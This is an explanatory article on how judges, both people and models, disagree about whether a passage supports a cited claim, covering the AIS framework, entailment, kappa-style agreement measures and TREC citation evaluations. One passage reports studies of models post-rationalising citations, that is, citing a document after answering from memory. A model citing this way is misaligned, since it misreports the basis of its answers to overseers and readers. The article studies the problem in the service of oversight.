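# Disagreement among judges over whether a passage supports a claim

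## What is a judge asked to decide?

Many AI systems now attach citations to what they write. They usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages relevant to a user's question, a language model writes an answer with those passages in its input, and sentences in the answer cite the passages they are based on. Source grounding is the requirement that a system tie its statements to passages a reader can inspect.

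A citation alone does little to prove that the source supports the statement. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit of search engines such as New Bing and Perplexity in which the references fully supported only 52% of the statements that cited them. A judge therefore has to compare the statement (the claim) with the piece of source text (the passage) and decide whether the passage is enough to back the claim, in which case it supports the claim. The judge may be a paid annotator, an ordinary reader, or another model acting as an automatic judge. Judges who see the same claim and passage often reach different verdicts, partly because the question is less definite than it looks.

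### Truth, support and use

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A user asks a chatbot for George Harrison's first solo album, and it names "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the chatbot replies that he was 25. Its source is a paragraph that gives Harrison's dates of birth and death (25 February 1943 and 29 November 2001), mentions his fame as lead guitarist of the Beatles, and gives the title and release month of his debut solo album.

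A sceptical reader could question three things about that reply: whether Harrison was 25 (truth), whether the paragraph is enough to back the statement that he was (support), and whether the model worked out the age from the paragraph or already had the answer from its training and attached the paragraph afterwards (actual use of the source).

A source that contains a mistake can support a false claim. Suppose a misprint in the paragraph put Harrison's birth in 1948. The paragraph would then support the false answer "20" instead of the true answer "25". Rashkin and colleagues instruct annotators to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, and leave that to a separate evaluation.

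Researchers' terms do not always distinguish whether a source supports a claim from whether the claim is true. *Nomad* (2026) uses "factuality" to mean whether cited sources support a report's claims. In its example, a sentence reports 15% revenue growth, but the cited source mentions 15% growth in users. The sentence fails on factuality in this sense even if revenue did grow 15%. Other researchers call the same property faithfulness or citation correctness.

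It is harder to judge whether a system actually used the document it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal influence on the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write that answer and then cite any document that agrees. Its output is identical to what a model relying on the document would have produced. Wallat and colleagues call citing this way post-rationalisation, and in their experiments it accounted for up to 57% of citations.

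Later experiments used different interventions and found lower rates. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value such as a date with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again; a model that still gave the original value must have relied on memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory, and in the four larger models at least 89% of those claims still carried a citation. The rate rose with the distance between the false date and the true one, so no single figure should carry much weight. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's own answer into a passage it had not cited. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, their baseline model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the edit, it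 cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. On two of their Wikipedia-based question sets, the citation moved to the edited passage for about 14% of claims.

These experimenters had to rerun the model on altered passages. A judge who sees only the finished claim and its passage cannot do that, and when a model has picked a passage that happens to agree with its memory, the text doesn't show that the model relied on memory. Abbas and colleagues report that a standard automatic judge separated memory from genuine use no better than chance. That result is slightly harder to interpret than it sounds, because their edits had removed the original value from every passage. The memory-based claims were therefore unsupported, and a competent judge of support should have caught many of them.

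For people who oversee AI, checking whether a passage supports a claim can be more practical than checking whether the claim is true. They may know nothing about the subject, and establishing the truth could mean redoing the research. To judge support, they need only compare the two texts in front of them. This makes source grounding attractive for scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI work that they cannot fully check themselves.

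### Entailment and the typical reader

Language researchers were studying entailment, a relation very close to support, well before chatbots began to cite sources. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini gave the working definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005): one text entails another if readers can infer the meaning of the second from the meaning of the first, as people would typically interpret it. A slightly later wording became standard, and NIST, the US standards agency, repeats it in *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011). Under that wording, the first text entails the second if a human reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true.

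Logicians and linguists use the word "entailment" more strictly. Poliak (2020) explains in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that, in the linguistic sense, a sentence A entails B only if B holds in every possible situation in which A holds. The looser standard admits inferences that are very probable but not certain. In one pair from the 2005 data, the passage described a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo, and the claim was that he died in 1993. He could have been wounded in the shooting and died in 1994. The organisers considered that possibility but labelled the pair true because the context seemed to imply a death in 1993.

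The 2005 challenge had two labels, true and false. Most later work uses three, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained with simple instructions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They gave online workers the caption of a photograph and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their examples were, in the same order, animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets sitting on a couch. Under this scheme, the Harrison paragraph entails that he was 25 when the album came out, contradicts the claim that he was 30, and is neutral on whether he enjoyed making the record.

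Yue and colleagues applied the three labels to citations, renaming them attributable, contradictory and extrapolatory. In one of their cases, a search engine gave German unemployment for 2020 as 4.31% but cited a page that gave 3.81%, which is a contradiction. In another, it gave a peak price for petrol in California but cited an article whose relevant lines covered only the national average and the number of expensive states. This is an extrapolation, because the source is on topic but neither supports nor contradicts the claim. A judge who could answer only "yes" or "no" would reject both claims without distinguishing between them.

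Entailment also depends on what the reader already knows. Bowman and colleagues told their workers to use the caption "and what you know about the world", and *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) kept the phrase when it extended the method to ordinary prose. Some such allowance seems unavoidable. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, a philosophical review of the definition, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) point out that "There are Algerians in Paris" should entail "There are Algerians in France", but that this works only for a reader who knows where Paris is. Readers differ in what they know, however. A New Zealander would infer at once that a musician from Tauranga is from New Zealand, but most other people have never heard of the place. Korman and colleagues conclude that entailment holds relative to a group of readers, so there may be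 no fact about whether one text entails another until the group is specified.

The standard definition concerns what a reader *would* infer, but readers overlook things. Someone who reads that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath will probably not reflect that Charles has no morbid fear of bathing, though it plainly follows. Korman and colleagues therefore prefer to ask what a reader would be *justified* in inferring. Korman and colleagues also separate inferring from believing. From "The moon is made of green cheese", a reader may properly infer that the moon is made of cheese without believing either sentence. A judge can therefore affirm that a passage supports a claim the judge knows to be false.

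Even a fixed group of readers may need a convention to agree on one label. Bowman and colleagues imagine two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event and neutral if they describe two sinkings, but readers can't tell from the sentences which is the case.

### The "according to" test

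Rashkin and colleagues designed a framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), to define attribution for text that a system writes from a source. A sentence *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a reader would affirm the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

The test needs a sentence that can be understood on its own. A reader can't tell from "He was 25 years old" who "he" is, or from "George Harrison was 25 years old" when this was true. Rashkin and colleagues therefore use the preceding conversation to restate the reply as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." They call the restatement an explicature, a linguistics term for a paraphrase that is true under the same conditions as the original and makes sense without any earlier text. They write the explicature of sentence *s* in context *c* as *E*(*c*, *s*), where the context consists of the preceding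 conversation and a time *t*. The time matters for a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which is clear but true only from a certain date onward. Some replies have no explicature. If the system had answered "it was 25", for example, a reader could not be sure that the number was someone's age.

With this in place, the full definition has four conditions:

1. The system supplies *P*, one or more parts of some body of sources, along with the sentence.
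2. The sentence is interpretable in its context, meaning that it has an explicature.
3. The explicature is a declarative sentence that stands alone once the time is known. A question such as "Have you heard that album?" drops out here.
4. A "generic hearer" will, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm the statement "According to *P*, *E*(*c*, *s*)", understood relative to time *t*.

Rashkin and colleagues judge that the passage supports the claim about Harrison's age, although the number 25 appears in it only as a day in February. To work out his age, the reader has to subtract 1943 from 1968 and see that his birthday in February falls before the release in November. A source can therefore support a claim in the AIS sense without containing the claim's words.

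Annotators answer two questions rather than working through the formal conditions. They first see the conversation and the system's reply, with the source hidden, and say whether all the information in the reply is interpretable to them. If it is, they then see the source and say whether it fully supports all the information in the reply. Otherwise, the task ends after the first question.

Rashkin and colleagues hid the source deliberately. People are used to helping a conversation along, so they expected readers to forgive a vague reply if the source could fill the gaps. A judge who could see the Harrison paragraph might read "it was 25" as his age without noticing that the reply alone didn't convey this. In their trials, hiding the source was crucial to making annotators strict about intelligibility.

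A judge decides whether the source fully supports a reply, and partial support counts as a no. If a reply says the New York subway opened in "late 1904" and the source says only "1904", the guidelines require the judge to answer no. A reply that strays from the user's question can still pass, because support doesn't depend on relevance. Five annotators judged each item, and the majority decided the verdict. Rashkin and colleagues describe the agreement among annotators as moderate to high.

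### Where the definition leaves room

The fourth condition depends mainly on two phrases, and neither has a fixed meaning. One is the "generic hearer", a hypothetical person. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators stand in for this hearer, and that their judgements will reflect differences in, for example, cultural background and expertise. They see such effects as to some extent inherent in using human judges. Their own annotators were nine full-time employees in Hyderabad, native speakers of Indian English without training in linguistics, and another team could bring different knowledge to the same passages.

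The Harrison example is on their list of difficult cases. To accept it, a reader has to take "his debut solo album" in the source as Harrison's. This seems obvious, but it depends on knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums. A companion example requires more background knowledge. The source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the full "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The times add up to 558, but a reader has grounds to affirm the claim only if they know that those three films make up the trilogy, and they may not notice that they used this knowledge.

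The definition also does not specify the "chosen level of confidence" or who chooses it. An example from Korman and colleagues suggests that setting a percentage would not be enough. In their passage, John has entered a raffle with a million tickets. He has almost certainly lost, yet "According to the passage, John lost the raffle" sounds wrong, because the passage does not give the result. The passage about the shootout in Guadalajara also leaves slight doubt about the date of the cardinal's death, but the organisers accepted that inference, so probability alone does not explain the difference between the two cases.

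The written guidelines limit annotators' discretion but do not eliminate it. Annotators must apply the "according to" test strictly and make no assumptions beyond what the text conveys, yet they are also told repeatedly to use their best judgement. Read literally, the ban on assumptions would cast doubt even on Harrison's age. Rashkin and colleagues say that AIS sets no policy on how far a system's output may move from its source's wording, and that users of the framework must set that limit themselves.

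Designers of newer tests draw this line in their instructions. The prompt for the automatic judge in *AttriSwarm* (2026) rules out outside knowledge but permits ordinary arithmetic. That allows the subtraction behind Harrison's age and the addition behind the 558 minutes. However, the fact that the three films form the trilogy is not in the passage, so a judge who follows the prompt exactly should reject the 558-minute claim. An annotator following the 2015 instructions, which appeal to what one knows about the world, could justifiably accept it.

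## How often do human judges disagree, and how is that measured?

In studies where several trained judges checked the same items, any two judges usually agreed on 83% to 92% of them, though agreement was as low as 67% for summaries that hospital doctors wrote. Agreement can be high even if the judges can't recognise a bad citation, because when most of the citations in a sample are sound, two judges who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time.

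### Raw agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose Ann and Ben check the same 100 pairs of claim and passage. Both say "supported" on 85 pairs and both say "unsupported" on 3. Only Ann says "supported" on 6 pairs, and only Ben says it on another 6. They agree on 88 pairs, so their raw agreement is 0.88.

Ann and Ben would have agreed on many of those pairs by chance. Each accepts 91 of the 100 pairs and rejects 9. If they had kept those totals but assigned their verdicts at random, both would have accepted about 82.8 pairs (0.91 × 0.91 × 100) and both would have rejected about 0.8 (0.09 × 0.09 × 100). Their expected agreement by chance is therefore about 0.836.

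Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure for two judges, compares the observed figure with the expected one:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is how much the two judges' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. For Ann and Ben, kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27.

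Suppose the sample had contained many more bad citations, so that both judges accepted 44 pairs, both rejected 44, and they disagreed on 12 as before. Each judge would then accept half the pairs, and chance alone would produce agreement of 0.50. Raw agreement would still be 0.88, but kappa would be 0.76.

| | Few rejections | Many rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "supported" | 85 | 44 |
| Both say "unsupported" | 3 | 44 |
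| Ann and Ben split | 12 | 12 |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Expected agreement | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Agreement on "supported" | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "unsupported" | 0.33 | 0.88 |

The last two rows show agreement on each verdict separately. The figure for "unsupported" is the share of all rejections, by either judge, that the other judge matched. In the sample with few rejections, Ann and Ben reject 9 pairs each, or 18 rejections in total. They both reject 3 of the same pairs, which accounts for 6 of the 18 rejections, so agreement on "unsupported" is 6/18, or 0.33. The same calculation for "supported" gives 170/182, or 0.93.

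Someone overseeing an AI system mostly wants a judge to flag bad citations. In this sample, Ben flagged only one in three of the citations that Ann flagged. An overseer would not suspect this from the judges' 88% agreement rate alone.

Researchers often compare kappa with a fixed threshold. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as one industry standard for strong agreement and adds that many texts recommend 0.80. At 0.60, Ann and Ben would fail on the sample with few rejections and pass on the other, although they disagreed on 12 pairs in each. Whether judges pass therefore depends on the mix of items in the sample as well as on how often they disagree.

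Real data can be more extreme than this example. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked a set of annotations for a task other than citation support. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the labels were "correct", so they would have agreed almost as often by chance.

Some researchers respond by estimating chance differently. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, is based on the assumption that judges guess only on a minority of hard items, so its estimate of chance agreement is low when one verdict dominates. On Ann and Ben's sample with few rejections, AC1 is 0.86. A researcher could correctly calculate either 0.27 or 0.86 for the same 100 pairs, depending on the measure. For an overseer, the agreement on "unsupported" is more useful than either figure because it answers the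 practical question and doesn't depend on assumptions about guessing. But it is less stable when rejections are rare. If Ann and Ben had both rejected just one of the pairs they split over, it would have risen from 0.33 to 0.42.

Studies with more than two judges need other measures. Fleiss' kappa works like Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from all the judges' verdicts pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement. It divides the rate at which two verdicts on the same item differ by the rate at which they would differ if all the verdicts were shuffled among the items, then subtracts the result from one. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means the judges agree only as well as shuffled verdicts would. Alpha still works when some judges have skipped some items, and on graded scales it can give small differences between verdicts less weight than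 large ones. For Ann and Ben's sample with few rejections, alpha is also 0.27.

Correcting for chance matters even more when judges have to find the evidence themselves. For *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), two annotators marked which sentences in each of 30 research papers made claims and which gave evidence. Evidence sentences made up less than 0.3% of the text. Two people who each marked 0.3% of the sentences at random would agree on about 99.4% of them, because both would leave nearly all of them unmarked, so raw agreement would be almost useless as a measure. Kappa was 0.66 for claims and 0.30 for evidence. The researchers attributed the lower figure partly to how rare evidence sentences were and partly to the annotators having several sentences to choose from for one claim, so they may choose differently and both be right. Judges who are given both the claim and the passage don't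 have to make that choice.

None of these measures shows who is right, since two judges who agree may have made the same mistake.

### Trained annotators

Rashkin and colleagues measured agreement on the AIS test in 2021. The systems they tested are now outdated, but the judges' task has changed little. Their nine annotators trained on a pilot of 50 to 100 items and had to write down a reason for every verdict. The researchers looked for common errors, gave the annotators feedback, and revised the guidelines. The main study used four datasets, with five annotators judging each item. Two of the researchers then judged 50 items from each of two datasets as experts. The table gives agreement on whether the source supported the text.

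| Text judged | Raw agreement between annotators | Alpha between annotators | Raw agreement with experts | Alpha with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Answers to questions in a conversation | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Chat about Wikipedia topics | 0.88 | 0.79 | not tested | not tested |
| Descriptions of tables | 0.92 | 0.74 | not tested | not tested |

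Raw agreement between annotators was nearly the same across the datasets. It was highest for the table descriptions and lowest for the Wikipedia chat, but alpha was higher for the chat than for the table descriptions. The mix of verdicts probably explains much of this. Sources supported between 85% and 91% of the table descriptions, depending on which system wrote them. In the Wikipedia chat, the rate ranged from 16% to 92%, so annotators saw many unsupported responses as well as many supported ones, and less of their agreement could be due to chance.

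Alpha was lowest for the news summaries, which required the most reading. By the end of the study, annotators spent an average of 264 seconds on a summary and 73 seconds on a conversational item. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the summaries were harder to judge because they were longer.

The annotators agreed less with the experts than with each other. On the news summaries, alpha was 0.69 among the annotators and 0.61 between the annotators and the experts. On the conversational answers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.54. Most disagreements between the two groups involved vague wording in the source or in the system's output, which the experts tended to judge more strictly than the annotators did.

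One of the disputed answers said that John Mayer created a charity called the Back to You fund in 2002. The source said that "mayer" created it. The annotators accepted the answer, but the experts rejected it because the source did not make it clear enough that this was John Mayer. The annotators had a reasonable case, since the next sentence of the source mentions sales of John Mayer guitar picks and T-shirts.

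The gap does not measure the annotators' error rate. The experts had helped design the framework, worked at their own pace, and discussed their answers until they reached a joint verdict. They could also mark either answer as acceptable for an item. Rashkin and colleagues point out that the experts had no more practice at the task than the annotators. The comparison does suggest that people who train together can settle on a shared level of strictness, which would make agreement within such a group a poor guide to how often an outsider would agree with them.

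The two groups differed much more over intelligibility, which annotators judge before they see the source. On the news summaries, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46. They agreed with the experts 60% of the time, with an alpha of about zero. One disputed summary said that a university lecturer, Dr Alex Russell, was sharing expert advice, and that anyone could improve their "tasting skills" in four hours. It did not specify what people would be tasting. The annotators found this clear enough, but the experts did not. Judges check support only for texts they find clear, so the two groups were partly disagreeing about which summaries to check.

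The annotators and experts agreed more closely on the conversational answers. They gave the same judgment about intelligibility 81% of the time, with an alpha of 0.54, compared with 96% and an alpha of 0.91 among the annotators themselves.

Chance-corrected agreement was similar in a later study with more categories. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted cited answers into four groups, according to whether the citation supported the answer, partly supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Three of the authors annotated two samples. Fleiss' kappa was 0.780 for answers and citations that software had generated from a database of facts, and 0.748 for those from ALCE, an existing benchmark of cited answers.

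The annotators discarded unclear items before anyone calculated these figures, which tends to raise agreement. The effect must be tiny for the software-generated sample, because they dropped only 2 of its 400 items. They dropped 24 of 300 from the ALCE sample. In the worst case, where all three annotators gave different answers on each of those 24, kappa would have been roughly 0.65 instead of 0.748. Unclear claims can make a noticeable difference. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims that an automatic judge had also checked, and the researchers and the judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. The figure rose to 75% when the study left out one system, whose claims were often hard to interpret.

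Hu and colleagues then kept only the items on which all three annotators agreed. The final ALCE set has 215 of the 276 items that were clear enough to judge, which suggests that the annotators were unanimous on about 78%. The set therefore tests automatic judges only on cases that people found relatively easy to agree on.

### Lawyers and doctors

Professional readers share training and vocabulary, but how closely they agree depends heavily on what they are judging. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had two annotators score legal text that a model had extracted from court judgments, using scales from 1 to 5 for qualities such as legal language. They gave exactly the same score between 64.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the quality. Exact agreement was lowest on how generally a legal issue was stated, yet the chance-corrected agreement reported for that scale was 0.93. The measure, Gwet's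 AC2, gives partial credit for near misses, and most scores were close to the top of the scale. The annotators were rating the quality of the text, so the 0.93 does not show how often lawyers would agree that a cited case supports a proposition.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, split GPT-4's answers to medical questions into separate statements. For 284 pairs of statement and source, three US-licensed doctors judged whether the source supported the statement. Agreement between two doctors was 83%, 85% or 88%, depending on which two were compared, and averaged 85.2%.

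The doctors' average agreement of 85.2% is hard to judge without knowing what share of the pairs they accepted. It would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70 if they accepted about half, but only about 0.18 if they accepted nine out of ten. The share was probably closer to half, because in the larger evaluation GPT-4's sources supported only 42% of its statements.

The procedure may also have raised agreement. Wu and colleagues asked the doctors whether a model's verdict on each pair was correct, instead of asking for a fresh verdict. Seeing the same verdict could have drawn all three doctors towards the same answer on doubtful pairs. Individual doctors matched the majority verdict 90% to 95% of the time, but each doctor's own vote counted towards that majority, so the figures for pairs of doctors better measure how often two people agree.

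Two annotators for *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gave the same grade to 64 of 70 clinical claims paired with verbatim quotations, a kappa of 0.85. The sample deliberately included many partly supported claims, and this mix again affects the agreement figures.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), by far the largest of these medical studies, had 25 clinicians check statements from hospital summaries against patients' records. The study covered 13,290 statements about 100 patients, and three clinicians judged each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's notes. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. The clinicians had to consult a whole set of notes instead of one short passage, so some may have disagreed because one found a relevant note that another had missed.

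Half of the material was summaries of each patient's stay that a model had written from the notes, and the other half was the summaries that hospital doctors had originally written. When the researchers broke the summaries into single facts, the clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time on facts from the model's summaries and 73.3% of the time on facts from the doctors' summaries. They agreed on whole sentences from the doctors' summaries 66.6% of the time.

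The hospital doctors could draw on bedside conversations and on notes from other wards that were missing from the dataset. Many of their statements therefore had no support in the available record, and the clinicians more often had to decide whether a statement was wrong or only missing from the record. Vague writing also contributed to the lower agreement, as nearly 20% of the sentences in the doctors' summaries were not complete, checkable statements. Vagueness cannot fully explain the difference, because only 0.4% of the single facts taken from those summaries had this problem, and agreement on them was still about 15 percentage points lower than on single facts from the model's summaries.

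Chung and colleagues also calculated agreement separately for statements that at least one clinician had given a particular verdict. Among single facts from the model's summaries, agreement was 88.7% where at least one clinician had said "supported", 34.0% where at least one had said "not supported", and 31.1% where at least one had said "not addressed". Gwet's AC1 was 0.88 for all these single facts, but 0.09 for the "not supported" group and 0.03 for the "not addressed" group.

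These figures are low partly because only statements that at least one person rejected were selected. That leaves out every statement that all three accepted, which removes most of the easy agreement. In the sample with few rejections, the same selection would leave 15 of Ann and Ben's pairs, and they agreed on 3 of those, or 20%. This is lower than their 0.33 agreement on "unsupported", although both figures come from the same verdicts. The clinicians' 34.0% is therefore not comparable with the 0.33.

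Even so, the clinicians often disagreed about which statements to reject. When only two of three clinicians give the same verdict, one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%. An average of 34.0% is about what would result if every statement in the group had split the clinicians two to one. Unanimous rejections would have raised the average, and three-way splits would have lowered it.

The labels may have made agreement harder. "Not supported" covered both statements that the record contradicted and statements that it supported only in part. A clinician who found most of a statement in the notes had to choose between accepting it and giving it the same label as an outright error.

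## Does a middle grade for partial support help?

Many citation tests now let judges answer "partial support", as well as "full support" or "no support", when a passage backs only some of the claim. The clinicians in the hospital study had no such option. The extra label lets judges describe mixed cases accurately, but it also gives them a second boundary to disagree about. In one study of nearly 11,000 citations, when people judged from scratch, their labels matched a model's much less often on "partial" than on "full".

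### Why yes or no was not enough

Suppose an answer says in one sentence that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites two web pages, one for each benefit. A judge who has to answer yes or no about each page must reject both, because neither supports the whole sentence, even though the two pages together do.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) use this example in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an audit of four AI search engines. Their annotators graded each citation as giving full, partial or no support. When a sentence had several citations, they also answered yes or no to whether the cited pages together fully supported it, a question based on the AIS test. A partly supporting citation counted as correct only if the pages together fully supported the sentence and no single page did. Both cycling citations therefore counted as correct. If the sentence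 had cited only the page about the heart, that citation would not have.

The middle grade in this audit allowed sources that each partially supported a sentence to be combined. The final verdict on the sentence was still yes or no, with no half points.

### How grades become scores

Half points came with the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of evaluations run by NIST. In 2024 TREC added a track for retrieval-augmented generation, in which research groups submit systems that answer questions and cite a passage for each sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. A citation earns 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Two scores follow:

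weighted precision = total points / number of citations judged

weighted recall = total points / number of sentences in the answer

Poor citations lower both precision and recall, while uncited sentences lower only recall. In the track's worked example, an answer has three sentences. The passage cited for the first partly supports it, the passage cited for the second fully supports it, and the third has no citation. The total is 1.5 points, so precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

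If another judge disagrees about the first sentence alone, both scores change:

| Verdict on the first sentence | Weighted precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Partial support | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Full support | 1.00 | 0.67 |

One step on the scale changes precision by 0.25 and recall by 0.17. The effect is smaller in longer answers, and with twelve cited sentences, one step changes precision by about 0.04.

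Under a strict yes-or-no rule, partial support would score zero. A dispute between "none" and "partial" would then have no effect on precision, but a dispute between "partial" and "full" would change it by 0.5 in this example. With half points, a dispute between neighbouring grades changes precision by less than that, but disputes at both boundaries affect it.

The weight of 0.5 is a convention. An answer with two half-supported sentences scores the same as an answer with one fully supported sentence and one unsupported one, though a reader might trust them very differently. As a rough check on the weight, Hu and colleagues split 200 partly supported answers from their benchmark into single facts and had people mark which facts the citation supported. On average, 58% were supported, so half a point was about right for that set. However, software had built those cases by deleting facts, and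 real citations may be more lopsided.

The TREC organisers don't always give partial support half a point. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that they kept the same weights for citations in the next year's track, but counted only facts that an answer fully supported when they measured whether it covered the essential facts about its topic.

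Another rule affects what "partial" means in TREC's results. Systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but the organisers had the resources to have only the first one judged. The cycling sentence would get full marks from Liu and colleagues but 0.5 from TREC, because TREC's judge would not see the page about cholesterol.

### People and GPT-4o on the same citations

Thakur and colleagues used the 2024 track to compare human judges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. NIST-trained judges gave 10,907 verdicts on answers from 45 systems across 36 topics, and GPT-4o graded the same sentence-passage pairs. The human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels on 22 topics, and saw its label before giving their own on the other 14.

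Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) also published a shorter account with NIST co-authors, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, which breaks down the verdicts. The table covers the 6,742 pairs that people judged from scratch.

| Human verdict | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
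| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

The two verdicts matched on 56% of pairs. Thakur and colleagues describe this as high agreement, but the percentages imply a kappa of only about 0.33. People chose "no support", the lowest grade, almost twice as often as GPT-4o did (2,338 times versus 1,211).

When either side gave a verdict of "full", the other side agreed 70% of the time, compared with 52% for "none" and 39% for "partial". About 83% of the disputes involved a "partial" verdict. Some of that is unavoidable because the middle grade has a neighbour in each direction, but the share would have been about 65% if each side had assigned grades at random while using each grade as often as it actually did.

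*AuthTrace* (2026) found the same problem in a different task. When a person and a model scored *AuthTrace* answers for correctness from 0 to 3, they disagreed mainly over whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2.

Merging "partial" with "none" in the TREC verdicts leaves only the strict question of whether the passage fully supports the sentence. Raw agreement then rises to about 74%. Merging categories can never lower raw agreement, so this rise proves little by itself, but kappa also rises, to about 0.47. People and GPT-4o therefore agreed more on the strict question than on the three-grade scale.

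The middle grade also widened the gap between the human and GPT-4o scores. People rated 41% of the pairs as fully supported and GPT-4o rated 46%, a difference of 5 percentage points. When partial support counts as half a point, the average score is 0.53 from the human verdicts and 0.64 from GPT-4o's. The gap more than doubles because GPT-4o gave half a point to many citations that people judged to give no support.

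A middle grade cannot account for every dispute. On 7.4% of the pairs, or about 500, one side chose "full" and the other "none".

People and GPT-4o still ranked the 45 systems in much the same order. Thakur and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.88 for precision and 0.89 for recall on the topics that people judged from scratch, and 0.79 and 0.82 on the other topics.

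Rankings can stay much the same despite many disputed verdicts because a judge who is generous to every system raises all their scores, and other differences tend to cancel out over many sentences. They cancel out much less within a single answer. When Thakur and colleagues compared scores for individual answers instead of whole systems, tau for the from-scratch topics fell to 0.47 for precision and 0.54 for recall. Upadhyay and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025 with a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, which closely reproduced the human ranking of systems but varied more on individual topics. A developer could use such a judge to choose between two systems, but its accuracy in ranking them is weak evidence that its verdict on any one citation is right.

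### Does seeing the model's label help?

The verdicts matched 72% of the time on the 14 topics where people saw GPT-4o's label first, compared with 56% on the topics they judged from scratch. Because the two figures come from different topics, the label may not explain the whole increase. GPT-4o graded 36% of the citations as partial in the from-scratch topics and 32% in the label-first topics, so the label-first topics may have had slightly fewer borderline cases.

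Seeing GPT-4o's label may also have swayed the judges. Disputes involving "partial" fell from 36.6% of pairs to 20.4%, while disputes between "full" and "none" barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.6%. This could have happened because unsure judges adopted the label, or because judges who saw it looked again and noticed a supporting phrase. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment in which people judged the same pairs with and without the label and someone checked the changed verdicts. Until then, 72% is a poor estimate of how often people would agree with GPT-4o if they judged independently.

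### Re-judging the disputed pairs

Thakur and colleagues also tried to find out whether the NIST judges or GPT-4o gave better verdicts. They randomly sampled 537 disputed pairs, drawing from every topic, and had another person grade them from scratch. On pairs from the from-scratch topics, the new judge matched the NIST judge 31% of the time and GPT-4o 51% of the time. On pairs from the other topics, the figures were 37% and 52%. They took this as a sign that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges of support.

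The evidence is weaker than it looks because the sample contained only pairs on which the NIST judge and GPT-4o had given different grades, so the new judge could agree with at most one of them on each pair. For the from-scratch topics, the new judge's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the NIST judge. These figures come from hard cases chosen for disagreement, so they are a poor guide to how well the new judge would agree with either on ordinary citations.

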